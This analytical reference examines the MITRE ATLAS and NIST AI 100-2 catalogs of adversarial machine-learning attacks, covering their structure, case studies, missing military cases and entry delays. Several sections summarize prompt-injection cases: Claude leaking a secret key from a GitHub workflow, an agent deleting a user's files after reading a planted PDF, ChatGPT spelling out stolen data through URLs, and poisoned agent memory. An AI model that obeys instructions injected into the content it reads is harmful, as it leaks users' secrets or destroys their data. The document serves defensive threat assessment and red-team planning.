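# Where adversarial machine learning catalog entries come from and what they leave out

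## The two catalogs and the terms they use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of defenses against those attacks. A spam filter, a face-recognition gate and a chatbot all learn their behavior from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Someone who can tamper with the examples, the inputs or the model can make such software fail in ways that ordinary software does not. Two public catalogs list these attacks. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy numbered AI 100-2. Security teams, including some that work on military systems, use both to decide what to defend against and what to test.

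### Four kinds of attack

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. One research team fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Another printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Both examples come from the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Evasion also works on files. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a string of characters that got malware past the antivirus product Cylance when they appended it to the malicious file.

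*Poisoning* happens earlier, while the model learns. The best-known case in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that launched on Twitter in March 2016 and learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to feed it racist and abusive language, partly through a command that made the bot repeat whatever they typed. Tay began producing similar language in conversations with other people, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. In a stealthier version, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training samples and later shows the same pattern to the finished model to trigger an error.

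In *model extraction*, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to learn how it works or to build a copy. A group at UC Berkeley did this to commercial translation services and got a replica of nearly the same quality. Inputs they designed to break the replica also made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, drop sentences or produce vulgar output. The group had used extraction to prepare for evasion, and Microsoft's security staff reported the same sequence from their own experience.

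*Prompt injection* is specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. An attacker writes an instruction into the material. In 2026 Microsoft researchers tested a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model respond to activity in a software repository on GitHub. They planted a message, worded as a compliance review, with instructions to read a secret key from the model's environment and print it without its first characters. The model did so, and GitHub's scanner didn't recognize the key because those characters were missing. This was an indirect injection, because the instructions were in content that the model fetched. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in.

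### ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with eleven other organizations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), gives as the motive a company survey in which 25 of 28 businesses reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix was meant for security analysts, so the founders copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of conventional hacking methods, which analysts already knew. The first version contained attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems.

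Version 2.0 came in 2021, with more contributors, including McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, and the present name. The team wanted a stronger name that would help adoption, Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The public website opened that June. Fourteen of the catalog's sixteen tactics came directly from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's release notes (2021).

A *tactic* is what the attacker wants at a given moment, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. A *technique* is a method of getting it. As before, the 2026 version has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the physical place where its sensors collect data. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in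 model or crafting deceptive inputs. The same technique can serve different tactics. MITRE links AML.T0015, fooling a model with a crafted input, to Defense Evasion in the Cylance case, to Impact in the translation case, and to Initial Access in a fraud against the face-recognition service of Shanghai's tax office, where it let the criminals log in as other people. ATLAS also lists *mitigations*, which are countermeasures such as a cap on the computing time that one request may use.

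The *case studies* hold the evidence. Each is the record of one event, with a short description, references and a few fixed fields. Two records show how the fields work:

| Field | Meaning | Tay | Cylance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Incident or Exercise | Incident | Exercise |
| Actor | Who carried out the attack | 4chan users | Skylight Cyber |
| Target | What they attacked | Microsoft's Tay chatbot | CylancePROTECT, Cylance Smart Antivirus |
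| Reporter | Who made it known | Microsoft | (no entry) |
| Date | When it happened | March 23, 2016 | September 7, 2019 |
| Date granularity | Precision of that date | Day | Day |
| Created date | When MITRE made the record | October 23, 2020 | December 3, 2020 |

The event dates need some care. When MITRE knows only the year, it enters January 1 and sets the granularity to "Year". In the GitHub case, the event date is the day Microsoft published its findings, five weeks after it told Anthropic about the flaw. The Cylance record is dated seven weeks after the blog post it cites as its source, which looks like a mistake.

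Below these fields, MITRE lists the steps in order and links each one to a technique and a tactic. Skylight's researchers read Cylance's public talks and patent filings (Reconnaissance) and had access to the product (AI Model Access). They turned on verbose logging, which exposed how the software scored files (Discovery). They used the scores to work out which attributes counted in a file's favor, and in the process found a second model that could override the first (Resource Development). They then gave malware the attributes of harmless files (AI Attack Staging), and it got past the detector (Defense Evasion). Since October 2021, each technique page has shown examples from such steps (MITRE, 2021), so readers can go from a technique to the events behind it.

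In MITRE's usage, an *Incident* is a case study of something a real attacker did, and an *Exercise* is a case study of something done by researchers or a red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Some case studies don't fit these definitions neatly. MITRE files the 2020 exposure of Clearview AI's source code as an Incident, although it was security researchers who found the badly configured server, and two of the four steps describe only what an adversary "could have" done next. One Exercise covers two Brown University researchers who rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 model from published information and broke into nothing. A count of Incidents will therefore probably differ from the number of real attacks by a few.

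A second label belongs to techniques. In September 2025 MITRE gave each one a *maturity*, meaning the level of evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) has the definitions:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it against such a system in a real incident.

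These maturity levels depend on what reaches the catalog and do not measure a technique's difficulty or danger. In ATLAS, searching journals and conference proceedings for details of the victim's models is Feasible, while searching preprint servers for the same details is Demonstrated. Journals are no harder for an attacker to read than preprints, so the labels presumably differ because a case study records someone searching preprint servers and none records someone searching journals or proceedings. A method that attackers used every week but kept secret would stay at Feasible or be absent from the catalog.

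The label also doesn't indicate the kind of target. Under MITRE's definition, the Shanghai fraud alone is enough to make evasion a Realized technique, so an engineer testing a missile seeker will see the same label as one testing a bank's login page.

MITRE has changed how it describes the evidence for its catalog. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2022) listed real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". A leaflet from November 2023 (MITRE, 2023) kept the first two but omitted academic research, though the catalog still includes techniques supported only by research, as its Feasible level shows.

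What a catalog of events contains also depends on who contributes to it. MITRE has said it collaborates with well over 100 organizations, including government bodies, and in 2023 it started an exploratory team on threats to AI with NATO. The project behind much of the recent growth is more commercial. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen organizations for more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Five are banks. The list includes Booz Allen Hamilton, which does a great deal of defense work, but no armed service or defense ministry.

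### NIST AI 100-2

The NIST document is closer to a textbook with an index. Its publication page lists Vassilev and five co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. They drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and published the current edition in March 2025.

Vassilev and colleagues first divide the field by type of system. *Predictive* AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as when a classifier labels a radar return as a truck. *Generative* AI produces new content such as text or images. For predictive systems, the main families of attack are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which include model extraction because it leaks information about the model. For generative systems, they are poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. Within each type of system,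 Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by four further properties.

The first is the life-cycle stage, which for predictive systems means training or deployment. The second is the attacker's goal. Three goals apply to both predictive and generative systems: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers (an "integrity violation") or to extract private information. A fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative systems and means getting around the restrictions that the developer built in.

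Capability is what the attacker can control or access. For predictive systems, the catalog lists six items: the training data, the labels on those data, the model's parameters, its source code, the inputs at the time of use, and query access (the ability to send the model questions and see the answers). Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing.

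Under this scheme, the attack using stickers on road signs is a deployment-time attack whose goal is an integrity violation. The attacker needs to control the input but not the training data. NIST discusses the attack among the white-box attacks and classifies it as evasion (NISTAML.022).

The NIST taxonomy does not claim to be complete. One preprint server alone held more than 11,000 references on the subject from 2021 to mid-2024, and the taxonomy covers only the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. It also leaves ordinary hacking to other taxonomies. That rule would exclude much of what ATLAS records, such as the stolen credentials and tampered software packages that let an intruder reach a model.

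ATLAS attaches events to techniques, while NIST AI 100-2 organizes a research literature. A new attack can enter the NIST taxonomy once researchers have studied it widely, even if no criminal has tried it. It can enter ATLAS as a case study once somebody has carried it out and somebody has described it publicly. An attack on a military system that the attacker and the victim both keep secret meets neither condition. An attack that appears in both catalogs has not necessarily been confirmed twice, because NIST AI 100-2 sometimes cites ATLAS. For evasion in malware detection, the NIST report cites four ATLAS case studies as examples, all of them demonstrations by researchers.

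Neither catalog's structure excludes military targets. The NIST scheme is independent of the type of data, and it mentions lidar, synthetic-aperture radar and infrared, all used in military sensing, as varieties of image. These types get only a single parenthesis, while cybersecurity data, in the same list, get a paragraph of cases dating back to 2006.

### How a red team might use them

MITRE recommends ATLAS for threat assessments and internal red teaming. When the catalog launched in 2020, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's center for AI and autonomy, said in a MITRE interview that a red team has to work with real threats, because a team that tries to imagine every possible weakness will never get anywhere.

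Suppose that a defense red team has to test a drone with automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies military objects in radar, infrared or optical data. With the NIST taxonomy, the team would start from what an enemy can control. The enemy probably cannot query the model or touch its training data but can repaint or cover its own vehicles, which points to evasion with little knowledge of the model. With ATLAS, the team could use the maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a way to prioritize threats, to select the techniques marked Realized, then read the linked case studies for steps to imitate. Those cases involve a tax fraud, a chatbot and some malware, not target recognition. Ready-made tools have a similar focus, since the first attack scenarios that MITRE's partners have scripted for automated testing are prompt injections against an organization's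 chatbot.

A team that worked only like this would test its drone against threats to banks and software companies. The question of this reference is whether defense red teams really do focus too much on civilian threats in this way. The answer depends on how much the public record of attacks differs from the attacks that take place, and whether military cases are missing from it for lasting reasons. It also depends on which sources defense test planners use. If they take their threats from classified intelligence on what a particular adversary can do, the gaps in the public catalogs may hardly affect them.

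## What the MITRE ATLAS case studies record

At the end of July 2026, MITRE ATLAS held 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them Exercises and 18 Incidents, so about three in four describe a test rather than a real attack. Just over half of the records are less than a year old. MITRE listed 15 case studies in October 2021 and 33 in September 2025, then added the other 35 in the next ten months.

MITRE labels each record an Exercise or an Incident, but it describes the attacker and target only in free text. The groupings by kind of attacker and target below therefore come from reading those fields and the description in all 68 records and putting each record in one group. Some placements are debatable. For example, five researchers who planted backdoors in Android apps count as academics, although MITRE's description puts them at Microsoft Research.

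### Attackers and reporters

| Who ran the Exercise | Entered by March 2025 | Entered since April 2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Independent researchers | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Academic and laboratory groups | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Microsoft's own security teams | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MITRE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A news outlet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Academic work has almost disappeared from the new entries. The only exception since April 2025 is work by a group from two Chinese universities and an Australian one, who found 20 ways to run code remotely through 11 toolkits for building language-model applications. NIST's authors found 11,000 references on a single preprint server, so academics are still publishing. The change is more likely in what MITRE collects, which fits with its 2023 leaflet, where MITRE stopped naming academic research among its evidence.

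Seven other publishers ran 20 of the 50 Exercises. The security blog Embrace the Red accounts for five, Microsoft's teams for four and Palo Alto Networks for three, while three other companies and one independent researcher have two each. One of the seven, the security firm Zenity, also worked with MITRE on the techniques for AI agents (language models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf) that entered the catalog in September 2025. Both of Zenity's Exercises attack Microsoft's Copilot products. In one, the victim was a customer-service agent that Zenity had built, modeled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. This isn't improper, but when a company helps define techniques and also supplies cases, the two aren't independent evidence.

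In nine of the 18 Incidents, MITRE doesn't know who the attackers were. The named attackers include 4chan users, a man who defrauded California's unemployment office, a gang that sells deepfake software, and three Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its Claude model. The only state actor among them is the Russian group APT28.

An attack is recorded as an Incident only if somebody notices it and wants it known. Security companies and corporate security teams reported ten of the 18 Incidents. Organizations whose own systems or services the attackers had abused reported six more. CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, is the only public body among the reporters, and the Clearview record lists no reporter.

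The reporters also supply the damage figures, some of which are not measured losses. For example, Oligo, a security company, found that attackers had been hijacking machines that run Ray, a framework for AI workloads, and valued the hardware at nearly $1 billion. Sysdig, another security company, put the worst-case cost of stolen access to a single language model at $46,000 a day.

### From malware detectors to agents

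| Target | Entered by March 2025 | Entered since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, assistants and agents | 8 | 28 |
| Malware, spam and phishing detectors | 6 | 2 |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 4 | 2 |
| Shared models, datasets, software and hosting | 5 | 5 |
| Other models (translation, images, phone apps) | 4 | 1 |
| None: an AI service was the attacker's tool | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 41 |

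The shift toward language models began earlier than the table suggests. Of the first 16 records in MITRE ATLAS, six concern security products, three concern face recognition, and only two (Tay and GPT-2) concern systems that generate text of their own. The seventeenth, added in March 2023, describes how an independent researcher extracted a secret key from a math-solving chatbot. Most of the records after it concern language models.

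These numbers partly reflect which systems researchers can easily test, so they don't measure what attackers do. Four records come from ten days in early 2026, and all four are about OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines. One independent researcher carried out two of the attacks, and two companies carried out one each. Anyone could download OpenClaw and try to break it. A system that few researchers can buy or query will get less of this attention, no matter how many people want to attack it.

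Also, only about half of the Incidents involve adversarial machine learning, where attackers try to mislead a model, corrupt its training data, copy it or get past its safeguards. Most of the others are ordinary thefts or intrusions that happened to involve AI. In December 2022, for example, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The package exposed sensitive information on the machines that installed it, but it did not cause any model to give a wrong answer.

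An Incident doesn't have to succeed either. Check Point, a security company, found malware containing an instruction that seemed meant to make AI-based scanners report it as harmless, but the instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tried. In July 2025 someone slipped code into Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the code in an update, and according to Amazon only a syntax error kept it from running. Both events are good evidence of what attackers want to do, but not of which attacks work.

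### The tax-office fraud

Attackers took $77 million in the fraud on the Shanghai tax office's face-recognition service, the largest sum in any of the Incidents. The fraud is also one of the few cases in which criminals made money by deceiving a model.

In a scheme that started in 2018, two people bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, and used the details to register accounts in the tax system. They bought cheap customized phones and obtained modified versions of Android for them, along with a virtual-camera app, which feeds prepared video to other software as if it came from the phone's camera. They used another program to turn the photographs into video and add effects such as blinking. They played this video to the face-recognition service, which accepted it as the person in the photograph. They had created a shell company, and used their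 access to send invoices through the tax system to supposed clients.

This prominent case is thinly documented. MITRE credits a security team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, as the reporter, but the only reference is a *Wall Street Journal* article from July 2021. MITRE created the record seven months before the article appeared, so its first source is not among the references. A reader can't tell from the record who lost the $77 million.

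For military testing, it matters that the fraudsters held the phone, because this let them bypass the camera and send the service any picture they liked. An enemy can't do that to a drone without first breaking into it, and can usually change only the scene in front of the sensor. A team testing target recognition could therefore copy almost none of the fraudsters' steps, even though the fraud counts as evasion.

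In the California case, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driver's licenses with other people's details and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig in the selfie that the identity service ID.me asked for. The check on the license failed, but the face matcher was presumably right, because the license photo and the selfie showed the same man.

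### A company attacks its own kind of detector

The first record in the file is a vendor Exercise. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks tried to evade a neural network that detects malware's control traffic, the messages an infected computer exchanges with the attacker's server. They found a published design for a related detector, collected about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packet headers, and trained a model on them. The model caught about 99% of the malicious traffic and raised a false alarm on about 0.01% of the rest. The researchers then removed header fields that control traffic doesn't usually need and kept adjusting the packets until the detector let them through, rating them harmless with more than 80% confidence.

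It's hard to tell which detector the researchers fooled. MITRE lists the target as the company's malware detection system, but in the description the researchers built a model on data similar to their production model's and then attacked "the model". The final step, an "online evasion" of a spyware detector, could have targeted either one. The only reference is an older paper by other authors, so it can't show which detector was attacked.

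The company's second record has a similar problem. MITRE names the company's own module as the target, but the steps describe a test on a publicly available detector of the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses. The detector had caught more than 70% of the addresses from 16 malware families. After the researchers inserted a single string into each address, the detector caught less than 25% of the addresses from each family.

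Both attacks are plausible, and the second has clear numbers. But the researchers in the first case knew what their company's product looked like, and an outsider would have had to guess. Five other records have no references, so readers have only MITRE's summary.

### LAMEHUG

One MITRE ATLAS record does list a defense target, Ukraine's security and defense sector. It covers LAMEHUG, new malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and that the record attributes to APT28.

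The attackers had taken over a government email account and used it to send out a compressed file named to look like a PDF appendix. The file contained a Python program. On an infected computer, the program sent requests in ordinary language to an online language model, which returned commands for that computer to run. The program was set up to collect files and send them to the attackers. Defenders can learn to recognize the commands that malware usually carries with it, but commands that a model generates during an attack may be harder to detect.

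In the LAMEHUG case, the attackers used a language model as a tool. They got in through a deceptive email and didn't attack any AI system belonging to the victims, and the record gives no sign that the victims had one. The case therefore doesn't involve evasion, poisoning, extraction or prompt injection. Two other records also describe AI services as tools for attackers. In one, spies sent commands to their malware through an OpenAI programming interface. In the other, Check Point showed that the chatbots Grok and Copilot could relay commands in much the same way.

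LAMEHUG is still an unusual record, with the only state attacker, the only defense victim and the only government reporter in the file. Someone searching ATLAS for military cases would find it and could easily mistake it for an attack on military AI. It also shows that a government at war will sometimes report an attack on its own defense sector publicly, and that MITRE will add it to ATLAS. But a warning about malware helps every office that might receive the same email and reveals little about Ukraine's weapons. A report that an enemy had fooled a targeting model would be much more sensitive.

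### No attack on a military model

None of the 68 records describes an attack on a weapon, a military sensor or target-recognition software. Apart from Ukraine's defense sector, the only government targets are the tax office in Shanghai and the unemployment agency in California.

The format of the records doesn't explain this, because MITRE accepts disguised targets. Some records identify the victim only as a "Commercial Face Identification Service" or a "New Microsoft AI Product". A defense ministry could likewise describe an attack on an infrared classifier without naming the maker or model. Either none has submitted such a record or MITRE hasn't published it. One of the disguised targets could have a military customer, but the records contain no sign of one.

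The case study in the file that comes closest to camouflage is a 2020 Exercise by MITRE's own red team. The team had a valid account with a commercial face-identification service and queried it to find out which people it could identify. The team then gathered similar public data, trained a stand-in model, and used that model to compute a pattern that would cause a chosen misidentification. To keep the pattern effective after printing and photographing, the team optimized it across many simulated changes in how it might appear on camera, a method called expectation over transformation. The team placed the printed patch in the scene, and the service made the intended mistakes.

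A team testing a drone could reuse the public data, the stand-in model and the printed pattern, but it would have to assume an attacker who has no account and cannot query the target model. MITRE gives no success rate, distance, lighting conditions or reference, so the record describes a method without its results. The Android app case is the only other Exercise that depends on an object in front of a camera.

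Other public collections don't offer an easy way to check what is missing. Four of the 68 records link to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, and the highest entry number among the four is 898. But that database also includes accidents and failures with no attacker, so its size doesn't show how many attacks MITRE has missed.

### Are the recorded attacks worth defending against?

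A planner also has to decide how seriously to take the cases ATLAS records. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined them in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* to work out when a company should pay for a *robust* model, one trained to withstand manipulated inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

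Their argument rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. Without training costs, their equation makes the two models equally good when

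*p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z*

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on normal inputs. (The simplified version in the paper omits a factor of *z*, but this doesn't affect the results drawn from it.) If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition simplifies to *z = pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Few robust models are that accurate, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against them.

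They then tested this view on published cases. From the ATLAS list they removed every case that had no other detailed reference, along with those that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. They added some well-known examples from elsewhere and ended up with eight, five of which are in ATLAS:

| ATLAS case | Their main reservation | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers found the flaw and disclosed it | A robust model, one of the only workable options |
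| Clearview AI leak | A basic security lapse came first | Keep original data offline and watermark the working copy; robust methods as a second line |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Other parts of the product still worked | None needed |
| Translation services | Copying one language pair is of little use to a thief | None needed |
| Tax-office fraud | Better identity checks already existed | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |

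On translation, they point out that the services cover more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to copy every pair and might as well build a new system. They also write that the attackers in the tax fraud case invoiced the government, whereas in MITRE's account the attackers invoiced supposed clients.

The judgments are sensible but rest on little evidence. Raff and colleagues estimated the attack rates from the scenarios and their own judgment, and they didn't test the remedies. Their filter also affected one of their findings. They report that they found no poisoning attack by someone with limited knowledge of the model, and suggest that such attacks are too difficult. But ATLAS has two Incidents that MITRE classes as poisoning. One is Tay, which they excluded by name. In the other, someone flooded the virus-sharing site VirusTotal with altered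 copies of a ransomware program, and several security vendors began classifying the files as that ransomware even though most wouldn't run. That record has no references, so their first rule excludes it.

None of the eight cases involves a chatbot or an agent, though most cases in the catalog now do. The newest records partly support the advice to fix the system around the model. After Microsoft showed that Claude could leak a secret key from a GitHub workflow, Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the sensitive files. But such fixes can also fail. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from composing web addresses because attackers could hide stolen data in them. Researchers at the security company Radware then gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and had it spell out the data by opening them in order.

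Raff and colleagues don't extend their advice to governments, whose adversaries include states with the resources to try many routes at once. In the 2025 conference version, they add that their ratings apply to the average company and not to any specific actor. Under their formula, if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, which is hardly extreme for a weapon, and the other numbers stay the same, the robust model could lose almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Nobody would field such a model, but the example shows how far the answer depends on harms that a business seldom faces. The Cylance verdict may also apply to military systems. It rested on the fact that anyone could obtain the product and take it apart, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to do the same.

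The remaining quantity is *p*, the rate of attack. Since July 2026, MITRE ATLAS has included advice on red teaming, which recommends ranking threats by likelihood and severity. Likelihood can't be estimated from the case studies, because they cover only what people published. Raff and colleagues suggest that a company audit a random sample of its model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on how many could be attacks. A target-recognition system used against an enemy only in war has no such decisions to audit beforehand.

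## How long attacks take to reach the catalogs

An attack that MITRE or NIST will eventually catalog may still be missing when a red team draws up its plan. In ATLAS, this delay is fairly easy to measure because each case study has an event date and a created date. The time between them is the *entry lag*. The NIST taxonomy doesn't record individual events, so the nearest equivalent is the time from an attack's first publication to the first edition that covers it.

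### Entry lag in ATLAS

Of the 68 case studies in MITRE's July 2026 file, 67 have usable dates. The case study on the malicious PyTorch package is the exception, because its created date is almost eleven months before the attack.

For the other 17 Incidents, the median lag is 337 days and the range is 36 to 1,675. For the 50 Exercises, the median is about 310 days and the range is 3 to 645. MITRE recorded nine of the 67 events within two months and took more than a year over 24 of them. In this table, the figures in brackets are the numbers of cases behind each median:

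| Year of the record | New records | Running total | Median lag in days, Incidents | Median lag in days, Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | 337 (4) | 349 (9) |
| 2021 | 0 | 13 | – | – |
| 2022 | 3 | 16 | – | 303 (2) |
| 2023 | 6 | 22 | 1,124 (1) | 182 (5) |
| 2024 | 0 | 22 | – | – |
| 2025 | 23 | 45 | 278 (8) | 374 (15) |
| 2026, to July | 23 | 68 | 206 (4) | 311 (19) |

The table groups attacks by the year MITRE recorded them because grouping them by the year they happened would make the delay for recent attacks look shorter than it is. An attack from 2026 can be in the file only if MITRE recorded it quickly.

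The overall figure for Incidents is misleading because all 13 records from 2020 describe events from before the catalog existed. The longest lag is 1,675 days, for Tay, which MITRE recorded on the catalog's first day. Without those 13 records, the median for Incidents drops to 211 days, while the median for Exercises stays at 310. Since the launch, MITRE has taken about seven months to record a typical real attack and ten to record a typical demonstration. This comparison includes only 13 Incidents, so the difference could be due to chance.

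There isn't much sign that attacks are reaching the catalogs faster. The median times for Incidents and Exercises were both lower in 2026 than in 2025, but the 2026 Incident median is based on four cases, and the 2026 Exercise median would be 331 days without four very fast OpenClaw records.

Some of these dates are imprecise, and others are wrong. MITRE gives only a month or a year for 27 of the 68 events, which usually puts the event date too early and makes the lag look longer. Other errors make the lag look shorter. MITRE dates a method of poisoning web-scale training data to June 2024, but the preprint number shows that the paper was out in February 2023. The record of 20 flaws in language-model toolkits has an event date in February 2025, but that paper was out by September 2023, so the case took about two and a half years to enter the catalog, more than twice the apparent lag. Two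 more records are marked as created in February 2022, although MITRE had already listed them in its October 2021 release notes. Correcting all four records does not change the Exercise median, because one lag moves above it and another moves below it.

The starting point varies too. The shortest lag for an Incident, 36 days, is for the copying of Anthropic's Claude model. MITRE dates the event to a single day in February 2026, but the copying took 16 million queries, too many to send in a day, so this is presumably when Anthropic made its accusation. For the hijacked Ray machines, MITRE counts from September 2023. The attacks had been going on for at least seven months when Oligo found them, so much of the 18-month lag passed before MITRE could have known. For the California unemployment fraud, which has the longest lag since the launch, MITRE counts from the first false claims, but a court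 didn't sentence the man until May 2023, five months before MITRE made the record.

### Why some attacks wait for years

In other cases the information was public and MITRE still took years. A paper published in December 2022 described attackers altering brand logos to get past a commercial detector of phishing pages. MITRE created its record nearly three years later, on September 29, 2025. According to MITRE's release notes, that month's update contained one new case study, which a user had submitted. The phishing case is the only record with a created date in that month, so it must be the one submitted, and it apparently entered the catalog because an outsider sent it in.

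In October 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF file, along with a claim that the computer was a virtual environment for safely testing dangerous commands. When a user asked Claude's computer-use agent to work with the file, the agent ran a command to delete the user's files. MITRE recorded the attack 463 days later, on January 30, 2026. A week after that, it recorded another HiddenLayer attack, on OpenClaw, that was three days old. Both attacks were indirect prompt injections by the same company, so the difference in delay is hard to explain except by what MITRE was paying attention to.

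Some late entries are probably deliberate backfilling. On November 7, 2025, MITRE created nine records, five of them about events from 2024. Two of these came from the blog Embrace the Red. In one, a shared document planted false memories in ChatGPT, and in the other, instructions to Google's Gemini took effect only when the user sent another message. MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and for delayed injections only that September, so it may well have gone back to older research for examples. In such cases, a long lag reflects when MITRE took up the topic, not neglect of the case.

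### The OpenClaw report

The OpenClaw case shows how fast MITRE can work when it chooses to. On January 25, 2026, an independent researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. He could read the credentials for connected services in the panels' settings, and in at least one case he gained full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran. The next day he showed that a poisoned add-on, or "skill", could make OpenClaw run commands on its users' machines. On February 1 the security company DepthFirst showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the whole computer. On February 3 HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, letting an attacker keep sending it commands.

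MITRE recorded all four attacks on February 6 and published an analysis three days later (MITRE, 2026), which Cunningham and Dotter call the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. It maps the attacks to techniques, graphs the routes an attacker could take and lists countermeasures. Someone running OpenClaw could learn within days that it was risky to let the agent use powerful tools on content from strangers.

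MITRE's report shows some signs of haste. MITRE describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw but also writes that all the techniques have been "demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild", and these claims are hard to reconcile. It lists the countermeasures for three techniques, including escape from the container, as "Still Under Investigation". According to the report, the poisoned skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour, whereas in MITRE's case study 16 people downloaded and ran it in eight hours. Both figures could be right if the researcher inflated the download counter, and the report mentions that he exploited weaknesses in an API. But a reader could easily mistake the larger number for a count of victims.

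A bigger problem is that MITRE infers the likelihood of attacks from researchers' exercises. It proposes using a technique's maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood" and picks out the techniques that recur across the four cases. In the announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes these as chokepoints "that adversaries rely on". But the file classes all four cases as Exercises, and as of July it contained no Incident involving OpenClaw. The recurring techniques are therefore ones that researchers relied on, and attackers may or may not rely on them too.

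### Release schedules

ATLAS had no regular update schedule for its first few years. MITRE lists 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025, some a month apart. The longest gap between updates was seven months, from March to October 2024. The created dates of the case studies in the file have a longer gap, with none between October 30, 2023 and March 14, 2025. MITRE published three updates during those 16 months, but any case studies they added do not have created dates from that time.

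By May 2026 MITRE had moved to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a way to deliver faster updates. So far this has not shortened the lag. The eleven case studies from June and July 2026 have a median lag of 331 days, and no case study has a created date in April or May. Monthly releases shorten the wait between finishing a record and publishing it, but most of the delay comes before MITRE takes up the case.

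MITRE updates ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional hacking, less often than ATLAS but more regularly. MITRE's *Version History* lists a major release every April and October since 2021, including the two months at either end of ATLAS's long pause in 2024. Smaller releases in between mostly correct errors. The October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and a campaign in which intruders used AI to break into Mexican government infrastructure. As of July, ATLAS had no case study of that breach, although it includes a few attacks in which AI was only the attacker's tool. An analyst who follows AI threats now has to check both catalogs.

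NIST updates its guidelines least often. It published the first version in January 2024 and the current edition in March 2025. It planned to update the report every year, according to the announcement that Narayanan (2025) reproduced in *NIST Report*, a message to an Auburn University mailing list. That made a new edition due around March 2026. None appears to exist as of autumn 2026, and NIST's page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists no newer edition. The page still has a June 2025 note about an error in the front matter that NIST intends to fix in a future revision.

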